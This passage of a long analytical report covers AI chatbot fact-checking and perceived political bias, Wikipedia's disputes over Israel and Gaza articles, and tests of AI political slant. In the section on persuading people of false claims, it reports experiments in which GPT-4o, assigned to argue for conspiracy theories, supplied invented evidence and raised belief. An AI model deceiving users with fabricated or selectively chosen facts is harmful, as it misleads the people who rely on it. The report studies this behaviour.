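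The study also had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their ratings. Participants could also trust a headline more without accepting the bot's sources. For example, a conservative could take a "True" verdict from the left-leaning bot seriously while still thinking Mother Jones is unreliable.

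Earlier work with a weaker bot was much less encouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people screenshots of fact-checks by ChatGPT, which had no web search. For one headline, the bot replied that its knowledge ended in 2021 but that Hillary Clinton was alive then. He and colleagues report that it labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, and that its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The newer bots could search for current evidence, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also concludes that giving models a curated database of evidence is currently the most promising approach.

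### When the bot's politics mattered

The one clear exception in study 1 concerned true headlines that helped the other side. To find it, He and colleagues used two distances. The first, $b$, is the gap between a participant's own politics and the politics that the participant attributed to the bot, both on a seven-point scale. The second, $h$, is the gap between the participant's politics and the side that the headline favours. In their model of how much trust in a true headline changed, the terms that depend on the bot are

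$$0.099b - 0.051bh$$

Each extra point of political distance between the user and the bot changes the gain in trust by $0.099 - 0.051h$. When $h$ is about 2, this is close to zero, so the bot's politics makes almost no difference. When $h$ is 4, each extra point reduces the gain by about 0.1.

Suppose a strong liberal checks a true headline that favours Republicans, so that $h$ is 4. If the liberal thinks the bot's politics are five points away from their own, the model predicts that their trust will rise by about 0.3 points less than if the bot seemed only two points away. The average gain from a correct verdict was 0.93, so this would be a sizeable loss. (For headlines close to the user's own politics, the formula implies that a distant bot would do better than a close one. Direct comparisons found no significant difference there.)

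He and colleagues also grouped the bots as close, mid-range or distant, by how politically close each participant perceived them to be. For true headlines politically distant from the participant, mid-range bots raised trust significantly more than distant ones. Close bots did not differ significantly from either. A bot may therefore not need to share a user's politics to get them to accept an unwelcome fact, as long as it doesn't seem to belong to the other side.

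This finding needs confirmation. Participants rated the bots' politics after using them, so some may have judged a bot hostile because it had just confirmed something they disliked. The pattern also did not appear for false headlines or in study 2, where most people had picked a bot from their own side and few had one whose politics were far from their own.

When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the bot with left-leaning sources, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This resembles the split between Perplexity and Grok on X, although more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot.

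Sorting by party did little harm in this experiment because both bots were usually right, but it may have opened a small partisan gap in trust. Before using the bots, conservatives and liberals in study 2 did not differ significantly in how much they trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After correct verdicts, conservatives trusted those headlines less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes, which the bots cited, may partly explain differences of this kind. If so, citing fact-checking sites may have made the bots slightly less persuasive to conservatives, even though it helped keep the bots accurate.

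### Whether people think machines are impartial

He and colleagues suggest that the bots' politics mattered so little because people tend to assume that machines are objective and accurate, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. If this assumption is strong enough, an AI assistant might escape the hostile media effect, in which partisans on both sides think the same coverage favours their opponents.

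Cloudy, Banks and Bowman found some support for this idea by attributing news stories to an AI journalist. The label made people more likely to think of the author as an objective machine, and people who thought so perceived less bias. The same team found this pattern in two further experiments, with 235 and 279 Americans, in *AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022). The effect also depended on how far the source was from the reader's own politics, but this influence differed between stories about abortion and vaccine mandates.

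An "AI" label can reduce perceived bias in this way and still lower readers' trust for other reasons. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. Someone may think a machine has no political motives and still expect it to make mistakes.

*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts. It asked half of them which post in each pair was more trustworthy, and the other half which they would rather read. The study randomly attributed the headlines to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly had no human staff. If the source made no difference, people would choose each type of source about 50% of the time.

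| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the respondent's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

People trusted "AI News", the AI outlet, no more than they trusted the other side's outlet. This was true for both divisive issues such as abortion and less divisive ones such as infrastructure, and even among people who generally trust AI. They trusted CBS News, the neutral human outlet, more than "AI News". Naming an AI instead of a human journalist as the article's author also made people 11 percentage points less likely to pick a post as the more trustworthy one.

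AI seems to do better as a fact-checker than as a news outlet. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved readers' ability to tell true from false when the readers knew AI was involved.

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) tested fact-checking labels on Republicans, who saw invented social media posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels on the false posts reduced reactions, reposts and comments more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but did not test this explanation. The effects were small, with labels of all kinds together reducing engagement by 1.8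 percentage points from a base of 57.5%. Because the sample contained no Democrats, the study can't show that both parties would accept the same label.

Most of these studies used an unnamed or invented AI, but real assistants have names and owners, and some have political reputations. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. A fact-check that both parties would otherwise accept could therefore lose some of that acceptance if it carries Grok's name.

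*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports the same conclusion. The stronger of its two treatments lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the LLM they had talked to was by 0.31 standard deviations, and slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots in general. Critics can therefore damage an assistant's reputation for impartiality whether or not its answers are slanted.

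### Persuading people of false claims

Some of the best evidence that chatbots can change minds comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked believers to describe a theory and explain why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

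Many psychologists had thought that facts would do little to change conspiracy believers' minds, because believers want their theories to be true. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had never met good counterarguments to their own version of the theory. Rand told MIT Sloan that the arguments vary from believer to believer, and that someone who hasn't heard them before won't be ready to rebut them. An LLM has enough information to respond to almost any of them.

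This success seems to come mainly from the chatbots' arguments rather than from the machine heuristic, the idea that AI persuades because it is free of human bias. Costello told Nautilus that his team tested this idea by telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The results did not support it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI".

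*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are persuaded only by sound arguments, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. A separate AI model with web search checked the LLM's factual claims and classed 91% of the theories as false.

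| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the LLM raised belief about as much as it lowered it. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

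Arguing against a theory had some advantages over arguing for it. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the LLM without safeguards argued in favour. It also improved the social media posts that participants drafted, while arguing in favour had little effect on them. Corrections in the first experiment reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

But participants were bad at noticing when the LLM was misleading them. When it promoted a theory, they rated its arguments as stronger than when it argued against one (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and found it more collaborative. They thought it was equally unbiased in both roles, even though about a quarter of its claims in favour of the theories were false.

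These experiments did not compare Democrats with Republicans, and their participants were unsure, whereas opponents on a contested fact often have firm views. But the results still suggest that a bot's evidence could be poor even if people in both parties change their minds after talking to it and call it unbiased.

Safeguards can help. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as effective at arguing against them. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote them.

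Even with the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, although only 5.9% of its claims in favour of them were false. Those false claims may account for some of the increase, but a model can also mislead people with accurate facts if it picks the ones that support a false conclusion and leaves out the rest. Checking each claim separately would not reveal this.

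## Wikipedia's disputes over Israel and Gaza

Over 25 years, Wikipedia's volunteer editors have developed rules for choosing which facts and sources to include, and people who distrust each other apply them to the same page. The resulting articles reach many people who never visit the site, because AI chatbots get a large share of their information there, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). On Israel and Gaza, editors following these rules have written long, heavily sourced articles, some of which one side firmly rejects.

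### Neutrality that depends on sources

The original version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy came close to requiring acceptance by opposing groups. Editors were to present facts and ideas "in such a fashion that both supporters and opponents can agree". The policy made an exception for ideologues who would never accept any view but their own.

Wikipedia's current policy requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their support in those sources, a principle Wikipedians call due weight. A view found in most reliable sources gets most of the space, a substantial minority view gets less, and a view found in hardly any may get none. Editors need to consider only how much support a sentence has in the books, journals and news reports they consider reliable, and no longer whether Israelis and Palestinians would both approve of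 it.

Under a related rule, editors state undisputed facts without attribution, in what they call Wikipedia's voice, but attribute seriously contested claims to the people who make them. They therefore have to judge how seriously reliable sources contest a claim. A government's denial may not be enough to make a claim seriously contested, because governments are often poor sources on their own conduct.

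A Wikipedia editor who is certain of a fact still can't add it until a reliable source has published it, according to a rule quoted in a draft article for The Signpost, the site's volunteer-run newspaper.

Much depends on which sources editors accept. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of the sources they argue about most, with grades that run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to blacklisted. Grades can differ by subject. In June 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The administrator who assessed their discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had not retracted misinformation. Editors still accept the ADL on antisemitism when Israel and Zionism are not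 involved.

Editors do not consider whether different groups trust a source when they assign these grades. They rate Fox News generally unreliable on politics, although most Republicans trust it. That grade may well be right, and fair grading will affect one side more if its sources are worse. But people who reject the grade will also reject text based on it. Any AI system that applies Wikipedia's rules, or rewrites its articles as Elon Musk's Grokipedia does, has to make the same choice about which sources to use.

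### How editors settle a dispute

When editors can't agree, they can open a request for comment, where anyone eligible can state a position and give reasons. An uninvolved editor, called the closer, then decides the outcome by considering how many people took each side and how strong their arguments are under Wikipedia's policies. Proposals to rename an article go through a similar process.

The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors, rules on conduct but not content, so its decisions do not settle whether an editor's text was accurate. It can ban editors for abuse, running fake accounts or canvassing, which means alerting selected editors to a discussion to sway it. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the topic, six of them described as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. A month earlier it had sanctioned three editors over their alleged part in a chat channel run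 by the advocacy group Tech for Palestine, according to Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025).

Wikipedia also lets each person undo others' work on articles about the conflict only once a day, and it allows only people whose accounts are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits to edit them. This account requirement keeps out many vandals and fake accounts, but also most ordinary readers, including many Israelis and Palestinians with direct knowledge of the events.

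Neither camp has the veto on Wikipedia that it has in Community Notes, because an article needs a title and a first sentence even when editors are deadlocked. When a discussion ends without consensus, the existing text usually stays, which helps whoever wrote it.

Sometimes editors can include both sides' wording. In June 2024 Israeli forces freed four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in an operation that killed many Palestinians. Wikipedia soon had two articles about it. One called it a rescue operation and relied on Israel's account, while the other called it a massacre and relied on the Gaza health ministry's figures. In January 2025 editors merged them into "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". Neither side would have chosen that title, but each kept its own word and could not remove the other's.

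### Renaming the genocide article

There was no such compromise for the article that an editor created in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". On 3 May 2024 editors began discussing three shorter titles. The discussion lasted more than two months, and Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) reproduces the closer's count:

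| Proposed title | Editors in favour |
|---|---|
| Gaza genocide question | 23 |
| Gaza genocide accusation | 26 |
| Gaza genocide | 32 |

Some editors supported more than one title. Joe Roe, the archaeologist who closed the discussion, later put the split at around 31 for "Gaza genocide" and 27 for the other two combined, a majority of about 53%. Roe still found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide" because its supporters had shown in detail that reliable sources used the phrase, and opponents had not convincingly rebutted them. Roe also gave less weight to comments that merely asserted "there is no Gaza genocide".

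Discounting those comments largely turned a dispute about Gaza into a dispute about sources. An editor's statement that Israel was not committing genocide counted for little, even though it answered the underlying question, while documentation of how scholars used the word counted for much more. The rule is sensible because anonymous volunteers have no special ability to judge whether a state intends to destroy a people, but it doesn't settle which experts to count.

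In 2024 the expert evidence was mixed. Supporters of the title "Gaza genocide" cited a Holocaust historian who said that genocide scholars had reached a consensus and a law professor who said the same of human rights lawyers. They also cited a poll of Middle East scholars in which a third called Israel's actions genocide and 41% called them major war crimes akin to genocide. The poll shows very broad condemnation but is poor evidence of a consensus on genocide, because about two-thirds of the scholars did not choose that answer.

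The results of source surveys also depend on who searches. A former editor told Jewish Journal that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is", since the larger camp will find more sources on its side. Editors could reduce this weakness by agreeing on search terms in advance and counting everything the search returns.

Supporters' second argument, which didn't need a consensus, was that a title can name an idea without endorsing it, as in Wikipedia's article on the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory. The disputed article's text fitted this reading in July 2024, when its first sentence stated that experts, governments, United Nations agencies and other organisations had accused Israel of genocide.

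Opponents also alleged a double standard, because another article was still called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel". An editor who had moderated such discussions replied that the titles could fairly differ if scholars called one event a genocide and not the other. That is correct under Wikipedia's rules, but it won't satisfy critics who think the scholars themselves are biased, as several told Jewish Journal. The editor thought that people who complain of bias on Wikipedia almost always object to bias in its academic sources.

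Some complaints were about particular sources. The article cited Anadolu Agency, a Turkish state outlet that Wikipedia editors rate generally unreliable on international politics, and The Canary, a British left-wing site they rate generally unreliable overall. If editors let such citations stand, they were not applying their own ratings consistently.

Critics also objected that the article stated the health ministry's death counts as fact, without attributing them to the ministry. The later household survey by Spagat and colleagues supports the editors' decision not to treat the ministry's count as inflated, although attributing the count would have been reasonable at the time.

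Later in 2024, editors agreed to add Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides. Stuart Marshall, who closed the discussion, wrote that the result rested on the strength of the arguments and that "it's not close", according to Jewish Journal.

### The opening sentence and Jimmy Wales's objection

The article had earlier opened by reporting an accusation, but by November 2025 its first sentence described the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. The evidence had also changed during 2025, when a UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars both concluded that Israel was committing genocide.

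Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected to the new wording on the article's discussion page on 2 November. Wales wrote in a personal capacity that the claim was "highly contested" and that stating it in Wikipedia's voice broke the neutrality policy, which no consensus of editors can override. In a CNN interview Wales called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time". (Some outlets reported that Wales had locked the page. An administrator had in fact done so on 28 October, before Wales joined the discussion, as Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025), in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame*, point out.)

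Wales also suggested an alternative opening, which Gizmodo quotes. The versions differ mainly in who makes the claim:

| Version | Substance of the opening | Who says it is genocide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Israel faces accusations of genocide | Experts, governments, UN agencies and others |
| November 2025 | Israel is carrying out a genocide | Wikipedia |
| Wales's proposal | Governments, NGOs and legal bodies have described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description | Some of those bodies, while others deny it |
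| November 2026 | Israel is carrying out a genocide | Wikipedia |

Most of the editors quoted in press coverage disagreed with Wales. One replied that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and several requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give partisan governments the same weight as the UN and human rights scholars. According to The Signpost, Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." An editor called Cortador responded that Wikipedia had never treated all voices as equal, and that if it did, its article on the Earth would present the planet's shape as debatable. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) also quotes an editor who accused Wales of yielding to political pressure and asking them to "betray scholarship".

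The editors were right that the article did not have to give the government's denial equal weight. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to weigh views in proportion to their support in reliable sources, and a government accused of genocide is not a reliable source on its own guilt. If an official denial were enough to require a balanced opening, any accused state could get one by denying the charge.

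Wales had a better case on attribution. The comparison with a flat Earth overstates the agreement, because the article itself says that some academics dispute whether the legal definition applies. Part of the difficulty is that genocide is a legal matter as well as a factual one. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. People who agree on every death and every destroyed hospital can still disagree about intent, or use a broader scholarly definition than the Convention's. The International Court of Justice has not given a final ruling in South Africa's case against Israel. It first held a state responsible for genocide in November 2026, in the case against Myanmar.

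Wales's own wording would probably have been easier for both sides to accept, but mainly because it contains so little information. It omits that the specialist bodies mostly support one side. A more informative opening could name the UN commission and the scholars' association, report their conclusion, and add that Israel rejects it and that the court has not decided. Many supporters of Israel would still dislike this opening, but they could check each claim in it.

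The opening sentence had not changed by November 2026. Israel's denial appears in the fourth paragraph, where it links to an article called "Gaza genocide denial". A reader might miss the link, but its title implies that the dispute is over, because "denial" usually refers to rejecting an established atrocity. The same paragraph describes an "increasing consensus" among genocide and legal scholars, which is a more cautious claim than the opening sentence.

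### The ADL's report on banned editors

In October 2026 the ADL published *Damage Done* (2026), which argues that Wikipedia banned editors without repairing their work. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) reports the study's main findings. The ADL found that 91% of one banned editor's contributions to six prominent articles, including "Hamas" and "Zionism", were still in place. It also identified 19 active accounts, 11 of them new to its research, that it believes are slanting articles on Israel.

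The 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the work of other experienced editors survived on the same pages. Other editors had plenty of chances to remove this editor's text, so its survival could mean that they found it sound, missed it or shared the editor's views. A ban for misconduct doesn't show that the text was wrong, but it is a good reason to check. The ADL's underlying complaint is fair in one respect. The Arbitration Committee rules only on conduct, so nobody has the job of reviewing what a banned editor leaves behind.

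The ADL's finding about latest edits is weaker. Of the 229 articles that at least two of the 19 accounts had edited, it found that the 11 new accounts had made the latest edit on about six in ten. The latest edit may have corrected only a comma, though Israel National News equates it with the page's current text. Very active editors will also often be the last to edit a page, especially when the articles were chosen because those editors had worked on them.

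The ADL's specific examples are more persuasive. On 10 October 2023, three days after Hamas's attack on Israel, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, human shields and rights abuses out of the main Hamas article into a separate article called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting nearly a million views a day. All the facts stayed on Wikipedia, but far fewer readers would have seen them. Establishing slant would also require knowing whether editors treat comparable material about the Israeli army the same way.

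The ADL's earlier report, *Editing for Hate* (March 2025), compared 30 "bad-faith" editors with three other groups. KVIA reported that the 30 were far more active, but high activity alone does not show bad faith. A researcher whose work the report cited, apparently the historian Shira Klein, complained in The Forward that the ADL and other pro-Israel groups had misused the findings. Klein's co-author, Jan Grabowski, disagreed with that criticism.

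The ADL reports that coordinated editing has since fallen by about 95%, and links this to scrutiny after its first report. That may be part of the explanation, but the Arbitration Committee had barred six pro-Palestinian editors from the topic two months before the report came out.

Other critics allege much larger networks. *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning* (Lir, 2026) blames a coordinated network of editors for one-sided framing and selective sourcing. Lir's Jerusalem Post article, *A Wikipedia editor helped keep the site pro-Palestinian*, treats a post by a user called JDiala as an admission of this. JDiala wrote in October 2026 that 10–15% of active accounts since the Hamas attack had either been JDiala's own fake accounts or belonged to people who coordinated with JDiala. Editors banned JDiala within a day. Fake accounts are a real problem in this topic, but the claim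 warrants an investigation and little more, because nobody has verified the figure and JDiala posted it while an appeal against an earlier ban was going badly.

### Tech for Palestine's report on outside pressure

Tech for Palestine published its reply, *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*, in November 2026. The reply lists 17 pro-Israel efforts to influence the encyclopedia since 2001 and describes nine as still active. It also calls on Wales to leave the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, partly because he once accepted a $900,000 prize from an Israeli foundation.

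Good independent evidence shows that some of these efforts took place. In 2008, leaked emails revealed a plan by CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog, to have sympathetic editors become administrators without disclosing their aims. At least five editors received lifetime bans. In 2023, an Israeli think tank, the Kohelet Policy Forum, confirmed that one of its staff had used fake accounts on Hebrew Wikipedia.

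Wikipedia has also come under political pressure. In 2025 a federal prosecutor in Washington suggested that Wikipedia's conduct could threaten the foundation's tax-exempt status, and House Republicans opened an investigation that cited the ADL's first report. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to expose the identities of editors whose work it considered antisemitic. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) describes a wider campaign by the American right, which accuses Wikipedia of political bias as well as antisemitism.

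But the report's title attributes to Israel many things that private organisations and American politicians did. The report's diagram of influence mixes documented relationships with plans and inferred effects, though it marks the plans and inferred effects with dashed lines.

Its most sweeping claim is that nothing in either ADL report survived scrutiny. That is difficult to believe, since the ADL accused Tech for Palestine of supporting a coordinated editing campaign and the Arbitration Committee had sanctioned editors over the group's own chat channel. Tech for Palestine answers that the ADL's data show only 260 edits in eight months, none to the core articles on the conflict. If so, the campaign existed but was small, and the ADL exaggerated its importance.

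Both organisations have an interest in the outcome. The ADL is attacking a community that downgraded it as a source, and Tech for Palestine is defending itself against an accusation of manipulation. Neither is a good judge of the other, but anyone can check the edits and rulings they cite.

### Why complaints from both sides don't show neutrality

Complaints from both pro-Israel and Palestinian groups are poor evidence that Wikipedia is roughly neutral, because of the hostile media effect. If editors rewrote the Gaza article to suit Israel, pro-Israel groups might still object to the text that remained, while Palestinian groups objected to the changes.

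The two complaints are compatible, because the ADL mainly objects to Wikipedia's text and Tech for Palestine mainly objects to the people trying to change it. The articles could be slanted against Israel while pro-Israel groups put improper pressure on Wikipedia's editors.

Treating balanced complaints as a sign of success would also reward complaining, because a group could shift the apparent midpoint just by publishing more reports. It would be more useful to sample disputed sentences, check whether the cited sources support them, and look for sources of equal quality that editors left out.

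Other language editions suggest that shared principles do not determine what articles say either. In 2021 Hebrew Wikipedia changed the title of its article on Israel's occupation of the West Bank from "occupation" to "rule". In December 2023 Arabic Wikipedia changed its logo to the colours of the Palestinian flag and suspended editing for a day in protest at the war. Much of the difference between editions probably comes from who edits them and which sources those editors read.

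### Larry Sanger's ban and politically mixed teams

In May 2026, Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, launched an "intellectual diversity" project to recruit conservative and pro-Israel editors. *ביקש לצרף עורכים פרו-ישראלים* (Edelson, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that Wikipedia indefinitely blocked him from editing in June. Editors accused him of skewing discussions. He replied that there had been no due process and that a "faceless mob" was blocking people. According to Edelson, the editor who led the push for the ban had earlier helped to freeze the opening of the article on Zionism in a form that Sanger's allies would find hostile.

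Inviting more conservatives to edit becomes canvassing only when they are sent to win a particular argument. That distinction is hard to apply when a project recruits people for their opinions. Even if the ban was justified, it may confirm the belief among Wikipedia's critics that pro-Israel editors are unwelcome, and so make the pool of editors less mixed.

Some evidence suggests that a politically mixed pool of editors helps. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy, Eamon Duede and James Evans analysed millions of edits to English Wikipedia's articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics by comparing how much the editor contributed to articles on conservative and liberal subjects. Surveys suggested that this measure was related to how editors described their own politics.

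The researchers then compared each article's quality with the political mix of its editors. Teams with balanced numbers of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles than politically uniform teams. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science. Mixed teams had longer and more substantive debates on discussion pages than teams of moderates, and they appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. This suggests that disagreement is most productive when people have to argue under common rules.

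The study measured quality with a program that predicts the grade Wikipedia's editors would give an article, from stub to featured article. Such programs rely on features like length, references and structure, so an article could score well and still be wrong about a contested fact or give most of its space to one side. The study also didn't ask liberal or conservative readers whether they accepted the articles.

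The study did not randomly assign editors to teams. Important subjects may attract both better writing and editors from both parties, and people who can't tolerate the other side may leave before they show up in the data. The second possibility matters especially for Israel and Gaza, because many Wikipedians avoid the topic and the Arbitration Committee has removed some of its most active participants. The study also measured a divide between American liberals and conservatives, and a team balanced between supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians may not do as well.

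## Tests of whether AI neutrality hides a slant

Wikipedia's editors argue about sources and wording on public discussion pages, so outsiders can see how they settled on a sentence. An AI assistant also chooses sources and wording, but it shows only the result. To learn whether its choices systematically favour one side, researchers have to compare many answers.

Slant can enter through the wording, the sources, what the assistant leaves out, or the answer itself, and a test that detects one kind can easily miss another.

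| Where the slant is | Example: the death toll in Gaza | A test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The label "Hamas-run" for one source and no label for the others | Readers or editors compare two versions that state the same facts |
| Sources | Only Israeli officials, or only Palestinian ones | Count the citations and compare them with the equally good sources available |
| Omissions | The health ministry's count without the household survey's higher estimate | Check the answer against a list of relevant facts drawn up in advance |
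| The answer itself | A lower number for one user than for another | Compare it with independent evidence, and repeat the question in other languages and from other accounts |

Most of the large published tests measure wording or the balance of arguments, so an assistant could do well on them and still get a number wrong.

### Neutral wording

People can often judge whether a sentence is neutrally worded without knowing whether it is true, and Wikipedia's edit history has many examples. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) used that history to test three models that are now old, the best of which was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Each model saw 300 passages, half of which editors had flagged as biased and half of which were the editors' corrected versions. With the best prompt, the models labelled 64% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

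Giving the models Wikipedia's rules or ten worked examples made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many passages biased and Mistral-Medium too few. The models seemed to react to individual strong words. For example, GPT-4 classed a passage as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the passage was only reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama one.

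GPT-4 did much better when the researchers asked it to fix biased passages. They showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by a Wikipedia editor, without revealing which was which. The participants picked GPT-4's rewrite as the more neutral about 70% of the time.

A model can be bad at recognising bias but good at removing it because the two tasks reward different things. When labelling passages, a model had to leave the neutral ones alone, and every false alarm counted as an error. When rewriting, it was told that each passage was biased and could change anything that seemed biased. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but these made up only 37% of the words it removed. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes.

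The judges also differed, since Wikipedia's editors decided which labels were correct and ordinary readers chose between the rewrites. Those readers found GPT-4's versions more fluent 61% of the time, so some may have chosen them for their better prose.

Rewriting a passage for tone can change what it claims about a contested fact. One passage stated that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions. An editor changed this to "treats", while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat" in one version. GPT-4's wording is more cautious and probably better, but choosing between them depends on whether the herbs work, and the readers had no medical evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues also didn't compare readers from opposing camps, so the 70% figure doesn't measure whether both camps accept the rewrites.

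A newer test gives little reason to trust models as judges of slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning and correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left and 2.0% of far-right content, though partisans could dispute the labels that counted as correct. This is a problem for the whole field, because AI models do the grading in most large tests of slant.

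### What readers of both parties perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had the public judge LLMs' answers to political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that they put 30 questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared anonymised answers and made 180,126 judgments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

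On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in all but one company's. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second, despite the company's commitment to unbiased output.

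The Democrats' judgments are more informative because the hostile media effect would lead them to see a slant against their own side, but they mostly reported one in its favour.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. People trusted the resulting answers more and found them less biased, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans. One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers thought it leaned left. Google's neutral answer presented strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

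That is a good answer to a question about values, but the same instruction could make an assistant worse on a contested fact. If someone asked whether Spencer Pratt had received no votes in an update of the Los Angeles count, an answer that presented both sides and noted the lack of consensus would seem neutral but mislead. Hall accepts this limit. He told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that people may even perceive a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as bias.

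Readers are also poor at detecting omissions on unfamiliar subjects. Most Americans know the main arguments about the death penalty, so they can notice when one is missing. But few know that Gaza's health ministry leaves bodies still under the rubble out of its death count, so few would notice if an answer omitted this.

### Developers' tests of their own models

AI companies have strong reasons to want a good score for neutrality. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of the American government, but it was unclear how companies could comply. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* objects that the policy gives no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. Fortune (2025) reported that complaints about bias can also become a serious business risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each responded with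 their own definition and test.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
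- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when there are several legitimate views
- refusing a political question without good reason

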